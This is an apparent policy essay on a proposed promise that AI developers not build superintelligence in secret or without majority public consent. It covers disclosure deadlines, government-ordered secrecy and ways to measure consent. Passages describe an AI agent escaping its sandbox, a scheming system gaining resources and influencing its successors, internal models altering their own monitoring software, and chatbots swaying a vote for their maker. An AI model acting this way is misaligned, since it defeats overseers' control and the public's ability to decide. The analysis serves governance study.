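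He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. That range is a guess, and most of the newcomers would know the system less well than the company's staff. But outside examiners still seem especially valuable for finding faults that a system conceals, because insiders have spent years on the project and badly want to believe the system is safe.

Kokotajlo's other argument applies even if the system does exactly what its owners want. The handful of people in charge could use it to take over the government or, less dramatically, to work out how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. He once thought the solution was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks that even good people would be tempted.

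Kokotajlo also expects the project's leaders to bring in the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it, and believed that secrecy kept the technology out of Chinese hands, would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. This is a reason not to count disclosure to the government as disclosure to the public. A reader replying to Kokotajlo's post argues that informing the president just moves the power from the company to the president, and that going public would not help either, because no existing procedure reliably combines the preferences of humanity. That is a serious problem for the consent clause but a smaller one for the secrecy clause, since people who know about a project can sue, strike or lobby against it without first agreeing on what they all want.

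Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He cites the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

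The claim about rivals looks less certain than it did in 2025. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, and Amodei has urged developers to improve theirs more slowly. If companies are holding back, news of one company's breakthrough could persuade the others to speed up. But secrecy would not prevent that for long, because no company will keep holding back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

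Kokotajlo proposes a compromise close to what the table above sets out. Under it, the public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making the decisions, scientists would study the models, and terrorists would not get the weights. He wants chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. That promise is almost the same as the secrecy clause. He is much less confident about these proposals than about the dangers.

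### How long companies keep capabilities to themselves

Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears of a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. Stix and colleagues collected a few examples of such delays. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and kept it inside the company for more than a year. These few cases include only systems that outsiders eventually heard about, so they could easily miss the longest delays.

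A newer case comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the government had been discussing them since the summer. The gap was therefore roughly three to six months, again within Kokotajlo's range. Outsiders can't calculate it more exactly because the companies have decided not to publish the dates.

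The faster AI progresses, the more a company can conceal by delaying an announcement for a given length of time. At the rate METR measured for OpenAI's models before February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.011 in six months. At the rate after February, it falls by about 0.078 in six months, which is nearly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Perplexity is a very incomplete measure of progress, as the previous section explained. But if the faster rate is even roughly right, a company that waits six months to announce a model today may be concealing a new generation of AI.

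### A secret intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is automated AI research that keeps speeding itself up until AI far surpasses people. A company in the middle of one would have stronger reasons for secrecy than any company has today.

Customers would matter less to a company whose model can do the work of AI researchers, because the model may earn more by improving the company's next model than by answering the public's questions. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could make the income from selling access look trivial. Selling access would also let rivals use the model. The company's leaders might also want secrecy because they fear that a frightened public would demand a shutdown or that the government would nationalise the firm. A government on their side might want secrecy for military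 reasons.

Secrecy would also cost less. To keep a large project secret, a government or company has to confine, watch and question its human workers, which is expensive and makes them work badly. Workers leak anyway. Google's employees exposed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Kokotajlo observes that an AGI project would need fewer people than those projects did.

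AI workers cannot go home or meet journalists. The company can record everything they write, question them as often as it likes and erase their memories afterwards. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of them. The company could also use AI to watch its remaining human staff for signs of leaks and to limit each employee to the information needed for one task. If it moved the researchers it no longer needed to other teams, there would be no wave of departures for outsiders to notice.

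Such a project may be hard to keep secret. Satellites can photograph data centres, investors want to see results before providing billions of dollars, and foreign spies may discover what the public does not know. Kokotajlo concedes that secrecy would be difficult if training required millions of conversations with customers. Several companies are also close to the frontier, so one would have to pull ahead without the others noticing.

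None of these obstacles rules out secrecy. A data centre that serves customers looks the same from above as one running AIs that do research, and the company would have built most of its data centres before the intelligence explosion began. It could fund the work by selling weaker models, or a government could pay for it. The company might need to keep the secret for only a few months. If an employee raised the alarm, people might dismiss them as one more person exaggerating what AI can do.

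A completely hidden intelligence explosion still seems unlikely. OpenAI publishes estimates of how much research its agents complete, which would be odd for a company planning to conceal that information. A partly hidden explosion is easier to imagine. The public would know, as it does now, that a company used AI in its research, but not that the research had become ten times faster. The secrecy clause therefore has to cover how a company uses its models internally as well as the existence of the project.

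### Systems that never leave the company

Stix and colleagues give several reasons why a system might be more dangerous inside a company than outside. Developers train released models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which refuse nothing. An internal system might be able to change the company's code, use its chips to train a successor, or alter the software meant to monitor it. Companies also have less commercial reason to make a system safe for their own staff than for paying customers.

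The study presents much of this as a possibility, because companies published almost nothing about their internal systems in 2025. It became more plausible in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox.

The study focuses on two scenarios. In one, a company automates its AI research with a scheming system, meaning one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. Before anyone detects it, the system gains access to more and more resources and may influence the design of its successors. In the other, the AI does what the company wants, and an internal intelligence explosion gives the company economic and political power that nobody outside can see. This weakens democratic institutions, either gradually or suddenly. These are the same two dangers Kokotajlo describes, with more detail about how a company would bring them about.

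Stix and colleagues recommend what they call targeted transparency. Before using a highly advanced system internally, a company would write a system card describing what the system can do, how the company has tested it and what safety measures apply. The company would share the card with selected people, including cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. The researchers also recommend tests for scheming before internal use, rules on who may use the system and for what, an oversight board with a team working under it, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. They suggest that governments could offer companies energy and better security in return for transparency.

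Kokotajlo wants far more people to see the evidence. Under his proposal, a company whose systems reached certain test scores would keep a public table of its best internal results. It would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under heavy monitoring, and it would publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is not endangering the public. Employees could criticise that argument on social media without asking permission.

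Targeted transparency, in which a company discloses its work only to a small group of officials, is easier for the company to accept and exposes less information to theft. It might well be enough to prevent accidents, but it would not satisfy the proposed promise, because those officials cannot agree to superintelligence on behalf of a public that has never heard of it. A sensible clause would require the company to send the full system card to the government and publish a summary for everyone else.

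### What a developer may reasonably hide

The best case for secrecy concerns model weights. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a proposal from the American firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, so it is difficult to judge how often such thefts succeed. But a single successful theft could give the thief a superintelligence, and publishing the weights would make theft unnecessary.

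The same evidence is a reason not to keep other things from the public. Harris and Harris think that at any given time the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does. If it does, a company that hides its models' capabilities is mainly hiding them from its own country.

Developers may also discover things that are dangerous to publish. In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so outsiders could study them safely.

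In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but attackers could presumably use the details before everyone has moved to newer systems.

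The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) argues that careful disclosure is essential when people need time to repair a system, but that slowing the research itself is a mistake, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. The point about confinement applies less well to model weights, because a rival needs a huge data centre to rebuild a model, whereas another mathematician can rediscover a theorem with one good idea.

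A secrecy clause should therefore let developers withhold dangerous details, but not the fact that a model can produce such findings. According to VandeHei, the companies told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The public could have used that information in the summer, when it was also evidence of how near superintelligence might be. The companies could have announced a major advance in mathematical research without naming any cipher. Even a vague announcement tells rivals that the advance is possible, but for a promise about superintelligence, that drawback seems worth accepting.

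### When a government orders secrecy

A government might run the project itself. Harris and Harris describe how the United States could do this using a secure new data centre, intelligence operations to disrupt foreign projects, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or small group could use the system unchecked. They also want democratic accountability and, eventually, a way for ordinary Americans to benefit from the technology.

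Such a project could comply with the secrecy clause if the government announced that it existed, what it was for and how capable its systems were, while classifying the methods and weights. Disclosing capabilities would be difficult because Harris and Harris want the project to turn each useful new ability quickly against America's adversaries, and a government is unlikely to publish abilities it is using for sabotage. Black bars cover part of the passage on what the system should be able to do even in their published proposal. A government that also hid the project's existence could break its promise for years, as the Soviet Union did after it signed the ban on biological weapons.

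A government could instead leave the work to companies and tell them to keep quiet. The dispute over cryptography in December 2026 shows how confusing this can become. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November. The NSA was also considering a rule giving it a first look at significant findings and another requiring security clearances for sensitive work.

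The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for one but that it is unclear whether every company complied. Two days after the Reuters story, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A week after the government's first announcement, the public still could not tell whether the government had ordered anything.

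The official silence also caused problems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Soghoian (2026) complains that neither the government nor the companies would name the affected algorithms and that, as far as he understood, the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy. Other people speculated. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard that someone had broken P-256, a method used across much of the internet, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed and expensive upgrade.

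Soghoian's complaint concerns a dangerous finding, which the secrecy clause would let a developer keep partly private. VandeHei says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This is closer to what the clause forbids. He compares it to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the cooperation over encryption. The arrangement may make the models safer, but it also lets officials know about a model near superintelligence, and decide what happens to it, before the public hears of it. The White House's AI task force seems likely to add to what officials know. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has told companies to report incidents, and that its head, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National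 Intelligence.

Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research, but he called encryption a bit of a special case. A developer making the proposed promise would have to state that superintelligence is not another special case.

A developer ordered to keep silent could still keep the promise by not building. The promise would be impossible to keep only if a government compelled the developer both to build and to stay silent, and the responsibility would then lie with the government. The promise should therefore not excuse secret building because of an informal request for silence, and it should require the developer to stop building if it receives a binding order. It could also commit the developer to state every month that it has received no such order. If the statements stopped, people would suspect that an order had arrived,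 although a court might decide that stopping them violated the order.

### What the developer would disclose, and when

Kokotajlo attaches no deadlines to his reporting duties, so a company could comply years late. The periods below are illustrative and meant to be much shorter than the three to nine months he thinks companies usually wait. At the pace METR measured after February 2026, log-perplexity falls by about 0.013 in 30 days and by 0.04 to 0.12 over three to nine months.

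| Event | What the government receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer plans a training run that it expects to cross the notice line | The plan and forecast, 30 days before the run | The purpose and expected abilities, 30 days before the run |
| A system crosses the notice line unexpectedly | Test results within 3 days | A summary within 14 days |
| The developer wants to use a system above the notice line internally | A full system card before first use | A summary within 14 days of first use |
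| AI takes over more of the developer's research | Detailed figures every 30 days | Main figures, and which decisions people still make, every 30 days |
| Somebody steals the weights | A report within 3 days | The fact of the theft within 30 days |
| A model finds something dangerous, such as a way to break encryption | Full details within 3 days | The kind of finding within 30 days, and details once it is safe |
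| A government orders the developer to keep silent | Notice that building has stopped | The fact of the order, on the same day if the law allows |

The board and the staff should receive the test results at least as early as the government does. Employees who do not know what their company's models can do cannot object or blow the whistle effectively. Some of these duties would go further than existing law, though California's disclosure law already requires developers to report the most serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days.

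Dangerous findings need the most flexible deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Ninety days is too short for cryptography, since Anthropic and OpenAI expect that replacing the affected methods in their own systems will take until the middle of 2027. A panel independent of both the developer and the intelligence agencies could review each delay every 90 days and end it once secrecy no longer protected anyone.

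A developer might also want to delay news of a capability, for example because a summary would help thieves decide what to steal. The panel could allow that too, provided the developer moved no closer to its stop line until the public had the information. The developer would then lose research time during the delay, which would give it a reason to ask for as short a delay as possible.

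## How majority public consent could be measured

Once a developer has told the public that superintelligence may be near, someone has to ask people whether the developer may continue. The consent clause requires that "a majority of the public has agreed", but it does not specify whether the public is one country or the world, or whether the majority is of all adults or only of those who vote. Nor does it specify what question people would answer, what they should know beforehand, how long their answer holds or whether they can change it. The promise should settle these points in advance, because a developer that settles them only when it wants to build will choose the terms under which it expects to win.

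### One country or the world

A vote in the developer's own country is the easiest to organise, because the country already has an electoral roll, polling stations and courts that can settle disputes. But a superintelligence built in California would also change the lives of people in Lagos and Jakarta. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous US vote would leave the other 96% without a say.

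The promise could instead require a majority in every affected country, which for superintelligence means nearly every country. This would give each country a veto. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations (UN) had a 95% chance of voting yes, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would vote yes would be 0.95 to the power of 193, or about 1 in 20,000. Countries influence each other, so the odds would be somewhat better, but a developer that accepted this rule would in effect be promising never to build superintelligence.

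A global vote would count everyone equally, but at present nobody can hold one. China has about a sixth of the world's population and no competitive national elections, and it is hard to imagine its government allowing a free campaign on superintelligence. The UN General Assembly is a poor substitute because each state has one vote, whatever its population. The 97 smallest members form a majority but have less than a twentieth of the world's people.

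A double majority seems the most sensible rule. Switzerland amends its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons both agree. A developer could likewise wait for majority consent both in its own country and in a random sample of the world's population. The global figure would be rough, since people in some countries are afraid to give their opinions to strangers, but requiring it would stop one rich country from deciding for everyone.

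### Voters, adults and everyone else

A referendum on superintelligence could pass without the consent of most eligible voters. If 60% of them took part and 55% of those voted yes, only 33% of eligible voters would have agreed. In the United States, which has roughly 245 million eligible voters, that would be about 81 million people, or 1% of humanity.

Legislators have sometimes guarded against narrow wins on low turnout by requiring yes votes from a minimum share of the electorate. When Scots voted in 1979 on having their own assembly, the British Parliament set that minimum at 40%. The yes side won 51.6% of the votes, but that was only 32.9% of the electorate, and Scotland waited another twenty years for its own legislature. On a 60% turnout, a 40% rule requires 67% of voters to say yes, and a rule requiring more than half the electorate would need over 83%.

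Read literally, the promise sets the strictest of these rules, because people who don't vote have not consented. Hardly any government could win office under that rule, so a developer might reasonably prefer the 40% rule. In that case, it should promise to wait for "a majority of voters, including at least 40% of the electorate" rather than a majority of the public. A minimum turnout would be a worse safeguard, because opponents could defeat the proposal by not voting.

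Electorates also leave people out. Children would live with superintelligence the longest but cannot vote, and most countries exclude foreign residents from national votes. A random sample of adults at least includes people who rarely vote. The price is sampling error. When opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error for a random sample of n people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

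At 95% confidence, the margin of error for a simple random sample is about 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 people and 6.9 points for 200. If 53% of the sample say yes, there is probably a majority in the population too if 2,000 people were polled, but it is hard to tell if only 200 were.

### What people have told pollsters

The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement on Superintelligence is the closest thing to a trial of the consent clause. For the poll, reported in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the promise's definition of superintelligence. They also read that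 proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

Of these adults, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that a further 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they wanted companies to develop it either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The firm classed another 16% as ambiguous. Transformer discloses that the Institute funds its publisher.

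Only 5% of respondents chose "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) treats this group as the only supporters of the status quo. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying in the release by Hardin that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because about 11% chose normal business processes, and many of them would presumably be content for companies to continue much as they do now.

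A developer seeking majority consent at the time of the poll would not have had it, since 64% would have refused under the conditions they saw. But the result could change a great deal if people came to believe that superintelligence was safe. If all of the 34% were satisfied, they and the 16% already in favor would total 50%, and the ambiguous 16% would decide the matter. The result therefore depends heavily on who tells the public that a system is safe, and whether people believe them. Asking people to approve superintelligence "if it is safe" would avoid this difficulty only by leaving the developer to judge safety for itself.

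The answers a poll offers can also affect the result. In an earlier YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 63% of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. That is twice the share who answered "never" in Bryson Gillette's survey. The difference is more likely due to Bryson Gillette offering a middle option, to wait until the technology was safe, than to people changing their minds between the two surveys.

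Views also varied with knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and found that 72% of high scorers were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. A high score therefore partly reflects having heard the warnings, and the gap does not show that a better-informed public would say no. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favorable to development, and 46% of them supported it without restrictions.

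### Wanting AI to slow down

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in 2026, especially after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Hendrix (2026) collects five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% think the use of AI is moving too quickly |
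| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 12% want companies to stop development, 43% to slow it down |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 30% want companies to stop, 47% to slow down, until someone can evaluate safety |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% think AI is developing too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71% think AI is advancing too quickly |

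*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports a similar result from a Wall Street Journal poll, in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

None of these polls asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, and no one can infer the answer from the results. Someone who wants AI to slow down may be happy to have superintelligence in 2040 but not in 2027. Someone else may think the current pace is about right because they like their coding assistant, but be horrified by a machine that outthinks everybody. Developers therefore can't count the 37% who told CBS they wanted to keep the current pace as votes for superintelligence, and campaigners can't count the 55% who wanted to slow down or stop as votes against it.

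Answers about stopping development are particularly unstable. Quinnipiac found two and a half times as much support for stopping as CBS had about a week earlier. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds temporary and sensible, while CBS offered only "stop development".

All these polls surveyed Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. A supporter of the Statement, commenting on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, wrote "I imagine global public opinion is similar". It may be, but the commenter offered no evidence, and a promise about humanity's consent could not rest on a guess about everyone else.

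### Four ways of asking

A developer could measure public consent through opinion polls, a referendum, a legislative vote, or a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and then vote. The costs and times below are rough estimates.

| | Opinion poll | Referendum | Vote of the legislature | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can call it | Anyone with the money | Usually a government or parliament; in some places citizens, by petition | Members of the legislature | Usually a government, though a company or charity can pay for one |
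| Cost | Tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars | Often over $100 million in a large country | Little beyond normal running costs | Several million dollars |
| Time | Days or weeks | Months, or years if it needs a new law | Days to years | Six months to a year |
| Main opening for manipulation | Wording, and hiding unwelcome results | Advertising and AI persuasion | Lobbying and donations | Choice of experts and organisers |
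| Legitimacy | Weak | Strong if turnout is high | Strong in law, weaker as evidence of what people want | Growing, but most people have never heard of one |

Polls alone are too weak to establish public consent. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes them as only broad indicators of what the public might think of a proposal. People answer in a few seconds, often about something they have never considered. Pollsters can partly fix this by presenting the arguments before asking for a decision. In a University of Maryland survey that did this for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, 60–64% of respondents found the arguments against it convincing, 74–81% found the arguments for it convincing, and 74% ultimately favoured a treaty. A developer could cheaply commission a similar survey on superintelligence every few months, provided that someone else chose the wording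 and published every result.

A referendum is the most direct way to measure majority consent, and voters can use one to reject a technology that is already built, as Austrians did with a nuclear power station in 1978. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no procedure for a national referendum. An American developer would have to settle for votes in individual states, such as California, or wait for Congress to create a procedure. Voters might also follow their party. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down, and President Trump has publicly rejected a slowdown.

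Congress could vote on superintelligence much sooner. Its members can question developers under oath, see classified evidence and write conditions into law. But Americans choose their representatives for many reasons, and few have voted based on a candidate's views on superintelligence, so a majority in Congress could approve something that most voters oppose. Still, Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide on superhuman AI, so some people may be willing to leave the details to officials.

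Members of a citizens' assembly have time to learn about a subject and hear from people who disagree with them, and they sometimes change their minds in surprising directions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an exercise on energy policy with people from California and Texas, after which Democrats were more positive about nuclear power and Republicans more open to a carbon tax. Assemblies are also hard to lobby in advance, because nobody knows who the members will be. But few other people go through the same process. If an assembly spent six months on the evidence and said yes while 64% of the public still said no, a developer could hardly claim that the public had agreed.

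Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 people chaired by a judge, recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then put the matter to a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change. A developer could likewise ask for an assembly to draft the question and the information for voters, followed by a vote of the whole electorate. This would probably take more than a year, which is one reason to set the notice line early.

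### An assembly for the whole world

The most ambitious plan comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They and Andrew Sorota recommended choosing citizens by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), published in September 2026, applies the idea to the calls for a slowdown.

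Landemore and Tang begin by explaining why companies that say they want to slow down do not. Each company worries that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments have the same worry about each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch a stag and eat for days. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small meal and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so he leaves only when he stops trusting the others.

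Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments need assurance more than force, and that assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could begin to provide verification. But they can't serve as the witness, because the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, which gives a rival government little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

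An essay from the previous month, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes how the world might work up to a global assembly in three tiers:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would combine the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for each region.
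2. People from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They would correct it and could replace parts of it.
3. Countries would hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which Landemore thinks the UN should convene, would ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks AI tools could let assemblies grow from tens or hundreds of members to tens of thousands while people still talk in small groups. With 10,000 members chosen at random, the margin of error would fall to about one percentage point. Parts of this already exist on a small scale. In 2022, Meta had almost 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss online harassment in small groups. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in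 one week.

Landemore acknowledges that the users of a few chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, and that the companies that run them have an interest in the result. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with a survey of people in 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. The final document would not be legally binding, and Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite but also violate.

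*AI and Democratic Publics* raises a broader objection. It criticises researchers for concentrating on selection by lot and deliberation, and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. The objection is fair when applied to a single global meeting, which would disband afterwards, while unions, churches and parties could continue pressing a developer to keep its promise.

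For the consent clause, the plan also needs a direct question about whether to build superintelligence at all, because Landemore's questions are about what AI is for and the September essay is about its pace. The lack of legal force matters less here than it would for a treaty, because a developer could promise to be bound by a no from the final assembly.

### California's deliberation law

Engaged California, a state programme, is the most developed public programme for this kind of consultation in the United States. Its first topic was the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. The Miami Herald reports that more than 900 people affected by the fires made over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options on a state website. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened a discussion of AI to all California residents. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI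 Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use.

A law enacted on 19 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), makes the programme permanent from January 2027. The legislative analysis in the California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) describes how the programme works. The Speaker of the Assembly, the leader of the state Senate and the Secretary of Government Operations can choose topics, but deliberation goes ahead only if the Legislature funds it. The state office that runs the programme must seek a diverse group of participants and report every year on who took part, what they recommended and what became of earlier recommendations.

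The law does not create a way of giving consent. Participants opt in instead of being chosen by lot, so the share of them who favour something can't be used to estimate the share of Californians who do. No one has to act on the results, either. For AI, the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* quotes an executive order directing departments to use the findings "to the extent practicable".

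Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 2103*, outside organisations can help pay for a deliberation, but those that do may not help choose the topic or take part. The same rule would suit the consent clause very well, because a developer could then pay for a vote on superintelligence without choosing the question, the experts or the organisers.

### Persuasion by the developers

The developer has a strong interest in a yes vote and more ways to get one than an ordinary campaigner. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026 and that Meta reports a similar number for its assistant. Many voters would presumably ask one of these systems what superintelligence is and how they should vote. If chatbots persuaded 5% of all voters to switch from no to yes, a 46% to 54% defeat would become a 51% to 49% victory.

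A model could favour its maker's project without the company intending it, because of the text it learned from or the way people trained it, and each user would see only one conversation. Bryson Gillette found that people who were bought in to superhuman AI were more likely than others to get their information from AI companies. Enthusiasts may simply be more likely to read company announcements, or the announcements may have made people more enthusiastic.

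Campaigners have started using AI in votes on other subjects. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) describes political groups using it to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, which he considers a threat to democracy. Opponents of superintelligence would campaign too (the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026), but they don't own the AI assistants on voters' phones.

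The promise could therefore commit the developer to some restraint during the campaign. Its models would answer questions about the vote using material approved by the citizens' assembly, and outside testers would check this by asking them thousands of questions. The developer would publish everything it spent and give the opposing campaign as much as it spent on its own. It could still tell people what they stood to gain. For example, it could legitimately offer to share the profits with every adult if it made the offer in public and in a form that a court would enforce, but a vague promise to do so a week before the vote would be closer to bribery.

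### How long a yes should last

A developer that may ask the public as often as it likes will eventually get the answer it wants. If 45% of the public supported superintelligence, an assembly of 200 people chosen at random would still produce a yes majority about 7% of the time by chance. Ten such assemblies would have about an even chance of producing at least one yes. The promise should therefore set a waiting period after a no, perhaps two years, and count every attempt.

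Consent should also expire, because people would be agreeing to a specific project with specific safeguards, and at the recent pace of progress that project could look very different after a year. Consent might reasonably cover systems up to a stated level of capability and lapse if the developer has not started training within twelve months.

Public consent becomes harder to withdraw as development proceeds. Before training starts, the public can change its mind at no risk, and during training the developer can still stop the run and lock away the weights. Once training ends, the company may depend on the system for its research, and hospitals and armies may soon depend on it too. A superintelligence that nobody can control would also not have to obey a vote. The developer should therefore ask for consent separately before training, before internal deployment and before release.

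Three referendums would be expensive, but voters could set limits in one referendum and leave the later decisions to a standing assembly bound by those limits. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests a similar role for assemblies, which could set limits for officials before an emergency and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. The standing assembly could also call a new vote if, say, two consecutive independent surveys showed that support had fallen below half, and the developer would pause until the result was known.

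## Whether developers need the public's consent

The proposed promise is voluntary, but some critics argue that developers already owe the public a say, so a developer that never promised anything would still do wrong by building superintelligence without asking. If these critics are mistaken, the consent clause offers more than a developer owes, and the developer could fairly add whatever exceptions it liked.

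The argument has four premises:

1. Building superintelligence puts everyone at serious risk.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk without the agreement of the people who would bear it.
3. A majority decision can stand for that agreement.
4. No existing institution has already given it.

If all four are true, a developer has to win a majority's agreement before it builds.

### How large the risk has to be

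The fullest ethical treatment is *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. He argues that people could build, perhaps quite soon, a machine far better than they are at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. He warns that unless its makers give it goals that suit human welfare, it may pursue other goals at our expense. He puts the current risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages, and cites a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

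Other people think the danger is tiny. In November 2025 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works for OpenAI. According to Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments set no safety standards. They were answering slightly different questions, since people could lose control and survive, but that hardly explains a gap of several thousand times. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the story of a coming superintelligence has very little to do with scientific consensus.

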